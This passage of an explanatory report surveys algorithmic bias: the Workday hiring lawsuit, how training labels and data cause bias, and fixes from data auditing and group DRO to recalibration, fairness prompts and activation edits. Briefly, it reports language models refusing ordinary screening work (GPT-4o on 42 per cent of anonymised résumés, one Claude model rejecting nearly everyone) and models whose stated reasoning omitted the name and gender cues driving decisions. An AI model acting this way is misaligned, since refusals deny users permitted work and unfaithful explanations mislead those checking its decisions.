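These decisions settled which claims could continue, but not whether the software discriminated. In 2024, the court held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Workday could be an "agent" of its customers if they had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

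The 2025 certification had to meet only a low standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Judge Rita Lin found it enough that Mobley had alleged a common policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She said the same evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Workday could later present evidence that the applicants' situations were too different for a joint case.

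In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law did not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive (2026) reports that Judge Lin rejected this argument in March. She dismissed the claim of an applicant with asthma who had survived cancer, because the complaint did not explain how the software discriminated based on physical disability. The revised complaint alleged that the software used signs associated with illness, such as employment gaps and medical leave.

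Lin allowed that claim to continue in June. She did not decide whether the software worked that way, because Workday had challenged only the applicant's right to add the new explanation. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she also let California claims continue for people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that the scoring and rejection decisions came from Workday's operations in California.

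By September 2026 the plaintiffs were seeking class-action status, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked Lin to deny that status and to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

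Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as race, age or disability. That would be relevant to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it doesn't rule out an unequal effect, which the health-cost algorithm had even though it didn't use race.

Workday makes stronger arguments in the November filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. If so, evidence of bias in one feature would not establish bias in the others. Workday further says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of people in the age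 group. The data exchanged in the case contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion about causation.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If otherwise similar employers interviewed 6 of every 100 older applicants without the feature and 3 of every 100 with it, the feature would halve older applicants' chances of an interview. Almost all of them would still report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer. To detect the effect, the court would need interview rates for everyone who applied, including younger applicants.

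### Which cases trace the harm to training data

The health-cost study has the best evidence about cause, because the researchers changed the label while keeping the patients, inputs and training method the same. The cost records were accurate, but they reflected unequal access to care, and the developer chose to treat cost as a measure of need.

The evidence suggests that the sepsis model's development data did not match the hospitals where staff used it, but does not establish that the model harmed a particular demographic group. The second version's improvement doesn't show which part of the mismatch mattered most, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis and added local training in the same release. Wong and colleagues could not evaluate the second version without local training, because every site had trained it on its own records.

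Amazon's tool probably learned its bias from past résumés, since it penalised words associated with women. But a shortage of women in the data doesn't fully explain the bias. If Amazon had hired 100 of 1,000 men and 10 of 100 women, the rates would have been equal, and the word "women's" would not have predicted rejection. The models must also have learned from records in which women succeeded less often than men, or treated similarity to earlier applicants as a sign of quality. The Reuters report doesn't establish which.

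Only the allegation that Earnest trained a model on staff members' discretionary decisions is clearly about inherited bias. The company chose to use college default rates as an input, and its rule about immigration status would have had the same effect without a trained model. The Apple Card inquiry found no unlawful discrimination that could be attributed to inherited bias or any other cause.

In the Workday case, a court could find that a feature had a disparate impact without deciding whether its training data caused it. To find out, researchers would need to retrain the feature with different data or labels and rescore the same applications, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients.

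## Corrections to the data, the labels and the training

Changing the label made the health-cost algorithm less biased because the label had caused the bias. Other biases require a change to the data or the training procedure, and a correction aimed at the wrong cause can fail to reduce the bias or make it worse.

### Checking the data for shortcuts

A developer can look for shortcuts in the data before training a model. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin photographs from two clinics, one of which mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and staff at one regularly put a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. A model trained on these photographs could learn to treat the camera or the ruler as a sign of cancer, and do worse on pictures taken with a phone.

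Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to find such features. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain that it gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here *Y* is the label, *A* is the attribute and *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose each clinic supplies half of the photographs, and cancer appears in 40 per cent of one clinic's pictures and 10 per cent of the other's. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.81 to 0.72 bits, or by about 11 per cent.

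Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. G-AUDIT measures it by training a separate network to predict, for example, the clinic from the photograph. If cancer affects the picture, G-AUDIT trains on cancerous and harmless lesions separately, because the network could otherwise predict the clinic just by detecting cancer. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a possible shortcut.

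Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 skin images.

| | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Height of the image in pixels | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can reveal the camera or the clinic. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark that was as informative as these attributes, trained a model, and then reversed the link between the mark and cancer. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case because at a real hospital the link would more likely disappear than reverse.

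The zero for skin colour means only that cancer was about equally common in the images of each skin colour. It doesn't show that the dataset has enough images of dark skin, or that a model would read them accurately. The tool can check only recorded information, so it couldn't test for rulers directly unless the records noted which photographs contained one. A high score may also belong to a legitimate sign of disease, so Drenkow and colleagues leave the final judgment to people who know the field.

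### Reweighting and collecting data

Reweighting gives more influence to people who are rare in the training data. If group A supplies 900 examples and group B supplies 100, the developer can multiply the penalty for each error on group B by nine, so that both groups have equal influence. Adding eight copies of each group B example has much the same effect. Both methods help if the model was missing a pattern that it could have learned from those 100 people. Neither adds information about anyone else in group B, and a model can end up memorising the few people whose examples carry so much weight.

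Collecting more data adds information, but the new patients may differ from those the model will serve. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals to test the effect of adding data. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, tested them on 400 others, and then repeated the training with 1,000 extra patients from another hospital. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of extra hospital.

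| | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median choice | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst choice | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst choice, after recalibration | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

At one hospital, extra data from any source raised accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but usually lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Those patients made up 5 per cent of the hospital's patients, or about 21 people in a test of 400, so one more mistake would lower their accuracy by almost 5 points. The researchers repeated each test on five splits of the data, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chance also exaggerates the spread in the table, because the best of a dozen noisy results will look good even if the choice of source makes no difference.

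The study is more convincing about rules for choosing a source. Tan, Shen and Chen tried picking the hospital with the largest share of patients from the group they wanted to help, the one with the most patients from that group, and the one whose patients in that group were most similar. None of these rules reliably predicted whether accuracy would improve.

The researchers found that accuracy varied with what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the predicted and actual shares of a group that have the outcome. If a model predicts that 10 per cent of a group will die and 20 per cent do, it must be wrong about at least 10 per cent of the group. The researchers therefore recommend adding data that reduces this difference. But a developer needs the group's outcomes to calculate it, and could use them to measure the model's accuracy for the group directly.

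They also say that recalibrating the models afterwards improved the worst results, but their figures show this only for White patients. They fitted the adjustment on 200 patients, who would have been mainly White at most of the hospitals, which may explain why it failed for other patients.

### Generating the missing examples

If there is too little data from real patients, a developer can have a model generate examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FairGen* for skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. The skin dataset had 2,150 images of five diseases, but only about 230 showed dark skin. Psoriasis, for instance, often looks greyish or violet on dark skin instead of pink, so a generator trained mostly on images of light skin might get the colour wrong.

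FairGen samples rare combinations of disease and skin tone more often during training. Physicians also compared pairs of generated images and chose the one that better matched the disease, and the researchers trained the generator to produce images more like the chosen ones. They then trained a diagnostic model on both real and generated images. The table gives this model's gaps between skin tones for the five diseases. Equal opportunity compares only true positive rates.

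| Training images | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 18.22 | 7.56 |
| Real, plus images from an ordinary generator | 25.04 | 8.19 |
| Real, plus images from FairGen | 4.51 | 2.70 |

The ordinary generator widened both gaps, much as generated biographies widened the gender gap in a language model. FairGen narrowed both gaps, but it also reweights the examples when training the final model, so its images may account for only part of the improvement.

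The paper's headline "fairness improvement" of 95.9 per cent for skin images matches the average size of the percentage changes in four measures. One measure roughly tripled, which counts as an improvement of about 200 per cent, and the other three fell by 42 to 75 per cent. The figure therefore does not mean that 95.9 per cent of the bias disappeared.

In a blind comparison with real images, experts more often chose the generated skin image as the better match for the disease, but they chose the generated brain scan only a quarter of the time. On datasets from other sources, FairGen did not score best on every fairness measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that a plausible image can still show medically wrong disease features, and they don't consider the method ready for clinical use.

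### Choosing a better label

Adding more patients, real or generated, would not have corrected the health-cost algorithm. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* calls the algorithm a classic case of both selection bias and proxy bias, but only proxy bias suggests the right remedy. A developer who treated the problem as selection bias might have added more Black patients, whose records would have shown the same low spending.

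A developer can choose a label by asking what a perfect model would tell the person making the decision. In the nursing programme, a hospital wants to know which patients would benefit from extra care. The number of chronic illnesses is a better proxy for this benefit than cost, but it is still imperfect because some very ill patients would gain little from more appointments. No record contains the benefit itself, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. The hospital could estimate it by allocating some places at random and comparing similar patients who did and did not receive one.

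Random allocation can also repair a label that a company already has. In the call centre that rated staff by calls closed per hour, the measure was unfair because some people took the difficult calls. If the company assigned calls at random for a month, everyone would get about the same mix, and the measure would be much fairer, though it would still reward people who hang up early.

Sometimes the better label arrives too late to use for training. A lender may wait decades to learn whether a mortgage is repaid in full, so it predicts missed payments in the first two years. It can check this substitute on old loans by comparing how often an early missed payment led to default in each group.

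A hospital may be able to record the right outcome for a few hundred people even if it can't do so for everyone. If clinicians assess patients' needs to check a proxy, as suggested earlier, the hospital can use the same assessments to correct the proxy. The clinicians' judgments may be biased too, so it would help to have two people assess each case and to check whether they disagree more about one group than another.

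### Training for the group with the largest error

Once the data and labels are fixed, the developer can change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average penalty with that of the group for which the model does worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P̂₍g₎ [ J(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and P̂₍g₎ is the training data from group *g*. As the model improves on one group, another may become the one it performs worst on, and training then concentrates on that group.

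The earlier symptom example shows the effect of this. The model had to give groups A and B the same prediction, although the risk was 20 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. Group A supplied 90 per cent of the data.

| | Prediction | Penalty, group A | Penalty, group B | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22% | 0.160 | 0.272 | 0.172 |
| Reweighting to equal influence | 30% | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.178 |
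| Group DRO | 40% | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.204 |

Group DRO makes the prediction correct for group B and 20 points too high for group A. It never switches to correcting the prediction for group A, because outcomes in group B are harder to predict, so group B's penalty stays higher even when its prediction is right.

The method works better when the model could serve every group but has learned a shortcut instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so being male was a good clue that someone had dark hair. The researchers treated each combination of gender and hair colour as a group.

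| | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Group DRO made no difference when the networks were fully trained. They were large enough to classify essentially every training photograph correctly, so no group had a penalty left to reduce, but what they had learned about blond men did not carry over to new photographs. Stopping training early prevented this, and group DRO then more than doubled accuracy for the worst group while lowering average accuracy by 3 points. To use group DRO, the developer must know each training example's group, which many companies do not record.

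Later results are less favourable. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods on seven image datasets and searched for the best settings for each method. They tuned ordinary training just as carefully and picked the version that came closest to the best result for every group. By their classification, group DRO did worse than this version for both groups on five datasets, mostly by less than a percentage point. It did better for both groups on one of the two skin-disease datasets.

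The two studies probably differ because they defined their groups differently. Sagawa and colleagues knew the shortcut in advance and defined the groups to expose it. In most of the newer tests, the groups were men and women, or younger and older patients, and no single shortcut explained the gap.

### Removing information about the group

Two of the methods that researchers tried on the Boston X-rays were forms of adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess the patient's group from the model's features. The model minimises

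J_disease − λ × J_group

where J_group is the second network's penalty for wrong guesses. The minus sign rewards the model for making the guesses fail, and λ sets how much this matters compared with predicting the disease.

If λ is too large, the model can lose medical information as well. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compares ways of training a model that describes chest X-rays. The adversarial version scored 9.36 on a measure of clinical quality, while the paper's own method scored 34.32. In the comparison by Tan, Hu and Zhang, an adversarial method improved results for both groups on three datasets, but on three others it improved them for the better-served group and worsened them for the other.

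In December 2025, a Harvard team led by Kun-Hsing Yu published FAIR-Path, which uses a different technique. Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* that the team tested four models on microscope slides of 20 types of cancer from many institutions. Accuracy differed between demographic groups in about 29 per cent of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men.

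Unequal sample sizes explained only some of these gaps. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, and the models became better at diagnosing them in those groups. The models may also have identified a cancer by the traces of a mutation that is common in one group and rarer in another.

FAIR-Path adds a step called contrastive learning, which trains a model to emphasise the differences between cancers and play down those between demographic groups. According to Caruso, this reduced the disparities by around 88 per cent. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the reduction as "up to 88.5%", which would make that figure the best result rather than a typical one. Neither figure shows whether the worse-served patients received more accurate diagnoses, or whether the gaps stay small at other hospitals. Yu's team is now studying bias in places with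 different patients and clinical practices.

The comparison by Tan, Hu and Zhang gives the technique some independent support. A similar contrastive method improved results for both groups on four of the seven datasets, more datasets than any other method designed for fairness.

### Whether a fair model should reveal the group

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that an accurate model often has to contain information about a patient's demographic group. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a model that predicts it well will flag more women, and its predictions alone will reveal something about a patient's sex. If a model's features reveal nothing about the group, it has to flag equal shares of both groups, a condition called demographic parity.

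This causes errors whenever base rates differ. Suppose 30 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have a disease, and the model flags 20 per cent of each. It must miss at least 10 of every 100 people in group A and wrongly flag at least 10 of every 100 in group B. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates:

error in A + error in B ≥ | p_A − p_B |

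A developer can instead remove group information only among people with the same outcome, so that ill men resemble ill women and healthy men resemble healthy women. This produces equalized odds and lets the base rates differ. Petersen and colleagues object to this version too, because if ill men usually have more severe disease than ill women, matching their features can give a moderately ill woman the same features as a severely ill man. The method also conflicts with calibration.

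In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They made the base rates more unequal by deleting half the positive cases from the group that had fewer. The table gives the gap in equalized odds, with the AUC in brackets, for six of the seven tasks.

| | Ordinary training | Group information removed | Removed among people with the same outcome |
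|---|---|---|---|
| American incomes | 0.28 (0.89) | 0.40 (0.79) | 0.08 (0.86) |
| Dutch census | 0.05 (0.90) | 0.31 (0.71) | 0.03 (0.89) |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.08 (0.75) | 0.14 (0.68) | 0.01 (0.75) |
| COMPAS | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.11 (0.64) | 0.04 (0.69) |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 (0.84) | 0.05 (0.83) | 0.02 (0.83) |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.09 (0.85) | 0.05 (0.84) | 0.01 (0.84) |

Removing group information widened the gap in four of the five tabular datasets and made predictions much less accurate. In the X-ray results, by contrast, the gap roughly halved and AUC barely fell. But the difference in positive predictive value between men and women roughly doubled, so a positive result became less comparable between the sexes.

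The removal was also incomplete. On the X-rays, a new classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the features with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that many earlier successes came from this kind of partial removal.

The main argument for removing demographic information is that models can use it as a shortcut. In the tests of 3,456 X-ray models, those that contained the least demographic information tended to have smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals. Parikh and colleagues accept that demographic shortcuts are a real danger, and that all their ordinary models contained more information about the group than accurate prediction required. They recommend keeping only as much as the task needs. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to remove. Parikh and colleagues did not test their models at new hospitals, so their experiments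 can't settle the question there.

Removing features can also make almost no difference. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes a model that reads pathology reports to identify where in the body a cancer is. Few of the model's features also helped to predict race, and removing them changed its performance for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points.

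### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the model does worse on the better-served group, which researchers call levelling down. Tan, Hu and Zhang guard against this by requiring that no group do worse than it would with ordinary training, a condition they call "fairness without harm". Their results for one set of skin images show why a correction can't be judged by the gap alone. The models had to recognise malignant lesions in younger and older patients. The figures are AUCs multiplied by 100.

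| | Worse-served age group | Better-served age group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 88.8 | 4.1 |
| Penalty for unequal predictions | 80.3 | 83.4 | 3.1 |
| Random changes to the training images | 84.7 | 89.7 | 5.0 |
| Bias mimicking, a sampling method | 86.5 | 89.5 | 3.0 |

The penalty reduced the gap between the two age groups by a quarter but made the model worse for both. Random changes to the images, such as rotating them, widened the gap without harming either group. Bias mimicking helped both age groups on this dataset, but it made results worse for both groups on three of the other datasets.

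Random changes to the images did not lower either group's average result on any of the seven datasets, and Tan, Hu and Zhang recommend that developers try them first. They also say the method consistently made results more equal, but the gap between the groups in accuracy or AUC widened on five of the seven datasets.

Levelling down also happens in business. After a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to make the audience for certain ads more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences the settlement measured but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. Under the settlement's measures, an ad that would have reached 1,000 men and 600 women could have counted as a success if it was shown to 500 of each instead.

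Levelling down makes one group worse off without benefiting anyone, as when developers make a model miss more cancers in one group to match its miss rate in another. If a nursing programme has 100 places, giving more of them to sicker Black patients leaves fewer for White patients, but this is not levelling down because every place still benefits someone.

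## Corrections made when the model is used

A hospital that buys a risk model usually cannot retrain it, but it can adjust the scores, choose its own cutoffs and check the results. A company that uses a language model through a supplier can change the instructions and the text it sends. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the company can also change the model's internal calculations while it runs.

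### Adjusting risk scores to local patients

Local recalibration replaces a model's score with how often the outcome occurs among local patients with similar scores. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of about 30 per cent and 90 of them have the disease, the hospital treats later scores of 30 per cent as 45 per cent. In practice, the hospital fits a rising curve through many such comparisons. The curve keeps patients in the same order, so recalibration cannot correct a poor ranking.

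In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) predicted which infections would resist particular antibiotics, using 7.5 million laboratory results from four American academic medical centres. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic one to three days before the laboratory reports which ones will work. Models trained at Stanford had a median calibration error of 0.32 (0 is perfect) on later patients at the same hospital. Recalibration reduced the error to 0.014, but this figure is too favourable because the researchers chose between adjustments using the same patients on whom they measured the error.

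A hospital that has just installed a model may have no outcomes to recalibrate with, but it may know how common the outcome is locally. It can then replace the training base rate with its own. The formula uses log-odds, L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]:

L(new risk) = L(model's risk) − L(training base rate) + L(local base rate)

Suppose 20 per cent of infections in the training data resisted an antibiotic, compared with 40 per cent at the local hospital. The model estimates that a patient has a 30 per cent risk of a resistant infection. The corrected log-odds are −0.85 + 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.13, which is a risk of 53 per cent. A doctor who would have prescribed the drug at a 30 per cent risk might now choose another.

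The formula's users, like Asiaee and Aryan, have to assume that patients with the same outcome have the same mix of features in both places. To test the formula, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models on data from three centres and applied them to the fourth. The adjustment reduced the calibration error in four of the five comparisons where base rates differed by at least 3 percentage points, and the average error fell from 0.061 to 0.037. In the other 15 comparisons, the average fell only from about 0.038 to 0.032, as expected when there is little to correct.

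The researchers used the fourth centre's actual resistance rate, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance. It would have to use an earlier year's figures, and one rate may not suit every ward. In a study they cite, the share of *E. coli* infections that ciprofloxacin could treat ranged from 64.5 to 95.1 per cent between units. The formula also fails if the features mean something different at the new hospital, for example because it keeps less complete records of past infections.

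### Separate adjustments for each group

If an outcome has become more common in only one group, a single correction will be too small for that group and too large for everyone else. Asiaee and Aryan therefore apply the formula to each group separately. They estimate each group's new base rate from the model's scores, without waiting for outcomes, then use that rate to correct the group's scores. Finally, they set a cutoff for each group so that the model flags the same share of every group, choosing the share with the lowest estimated error.

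In simulated data, one group's base rate rose from 30 to 50 per cent and the other's fell from 50 to 30. The method reduced the gap in the share flagged from 10.6 to 2.0 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. But the gap in equalized odds grew from 2.9 to about 15 points, because the method flagged nearly equal shares of two groups with different base rates. Most of the reduction in the share-flagged gap came from the separate cutoffs, which reduced it to 2.3 points without the base-rate correction.

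The correction reduces accuracy more when the groups' base rates are further apart. On American census records, accuracy fell from 85.5 to 85.0 per cent with base rates of 20 and 25 per cent, and from 84.6 to 82.1 per cent with base rates of 15 and 40 per cent. Asiaee and Aryan created these differences by resampling the records in a way that satisfied their assumption, so a real change of population could be harder to correct.

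An organisation that has outcome data can instead choose cutoffs that equalise errors between groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tried this on simulated patient data covering 16 diseases. They compared groups with different health insurance and kept overall accuracy to at least 96 per cent of its original level. Separate cutoffs narrowed the gap in equalized odds in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. Recalibrating each group's scores without changing the cutoff improved calibration in 33 runs, but it narrowed the gap in only 19 and widened it in 28. They built the bias into the data, so the size of the improvement is a poor guide to what real hospitals would achieve. The runs still show that a hospital can't assume better calibration will make errors more equal.

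Separate cutoffs also raise a legal difficulty. The organisation has to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and it can treat two people with the same score differently because they belong to different groups. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that applies separate cutoffs to a screening model's scores could break that rule, but using a single cutoff could expose it to a claim of disparate impact. Roy and colleagues say that hospitals using separate cutoffs would also need explicit legal, ethical and clinical oversight.

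### Instructions to be fair

The easiest correction for a language model is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (December 2025), Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz tested whether such a sentence could reduce socioeconomic bias. They wrote two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. In one version of the diagnostic case, the patient was a male banker from Texas, and in the other, an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. The added sentence told the model to remove all irrelevant facts before deciding.

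Six models answered each version ten times with the instruction and ten times without it, for 480 answers in total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the wealthier patient first.

| | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment | Treatment, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
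| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| Average | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

The average gap fell from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. But the instruction closed the diagnosis gap completely in only two models, and the gap widened in three others. Grok's gap shrank mainly because Grok began to misdiagnose the banker. The study used only two cases, so the results may not apply to other illnesses. The versions differ in sex and nationality as well as wealth, so the study can't show which detail the models reacted to.

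Results in hiring are less encouraging. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The models scored the female versions 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the applicant's name and gender made no meaningful difference to this gap overall. The gap shrank by a fifth to a half in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

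*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neither a statement encouraging diversity nor a request for reasons consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons made models up to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone. Instructions also failed to remove the racial gap in the triage decisions made by the teams of models.

### What happened when the prompts became realistic

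Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a reason why an instruction that removes bias in a test can fail in use. Earlier studies had reported that simple instructions removed race and gender bias from hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks repeated those tests with 111 real résumés from information technology, changing the names to suggest Black or White men or women. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With these instructions, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero in the simple tests.

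They then added details that a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The instructions against bias stayed in the prompt, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. With details about Meta, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

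Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. The racial gap disappeared when these three models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to select only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For this last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity taken from Meta's careers page had caused the bias, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted those phrases.

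The problem did not show up in the models' explanations either. In one test, changing the name or gender altered Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but race and gender never appeared in its reasoning. A company therefore has to run the swap test on the exact prompt its recruiters use, and repeat it whenever someone edits the job requirements or the company description.

### Removing names and other details

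A company can also delete the information before the model receives it. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program that replaced every name with a placeholder, and this removed almost all of the gender effect. That result was inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the name, but it does show that the program recognised Japanese names reliably. GPT-4o refused to answer 42 per cent of the time when it received the placeholder, so an employer would have to make sure that its system didn't count those refusals as rejections.

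Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and gender other than names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore and 4,000 variants without names, which differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models tested could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Across 18 models, the outcomes favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and White men, although the qualifications were identical.

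The languages listed on the résumés revealed ethnicity, and the hobbies and activities revealed gender. When the researchers removed the languages, Gemini 3 Flash's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. An employer could delete languages from applications for jobs that don't require them. The researchers chose deliberately stereotyped details, such as baking for women and martial arts for men, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

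Some résumé details that suggest an applicant's race are also qualifications. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Deleting the college would remove the clue to race, but also information that an employer may have good reason to use.

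### Editing the model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks's own solution leaves the résumé intact and changes how the model processes it. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for descriptions of White people and of Black people, and took the difference between the two averages as a "direction" that represents race. They did the same for gender. While the model reads an application, they change each activation *v* as follows:

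v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

Here *u* is the direction, *v · u* is the activation's position along it, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If descriptions of White people average 3 along the direction and those of Black people average −1, the edit sets every applicant's position to 1 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Setting the position to zero instead badly damaged some models.

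The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all. It worked with different companies and with the demand for the top 10 per cent. The directions came from a separate set of short artificial examples that used names and explicit descriptions, but the edit also reduced the bias connected with colleges. This is good evidence that the edit changed something more general than the model's response to particular names.

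The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In tests without bias, it changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models, because the method requires access to the weights. A company that rents GPT or Claude would need the supplier to make the edit. The study compared only Black applicants with White applicants and men with women, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. In medicine, the same edit could remove useful information about a patient's sex.

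A bank could use similar edits to look for hidden bias. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests models whose credit decisions appear equal by adding the difference between two groups to the models' activations and counting how many decisions change.

### Local guidelines and models that adapt

Unlike these corrections, retrieval can supply knowledge about a hospital or its patients that the model lacks. It searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. When a doctor asks about a urinary infection, for example, the system could include the hospital's own antibiotic guideline.

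*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which retrieval made medical answers more accurate and reduced invented facts, but no evidence that it narrows gaps between groups. Retrieval also needs good documents about the patients concerned, which are scarcest for marginalised groups, poor regions and less widely spoken languages. In the LiveMedBench experiment, access to references helped a weak model much more than a strong one.

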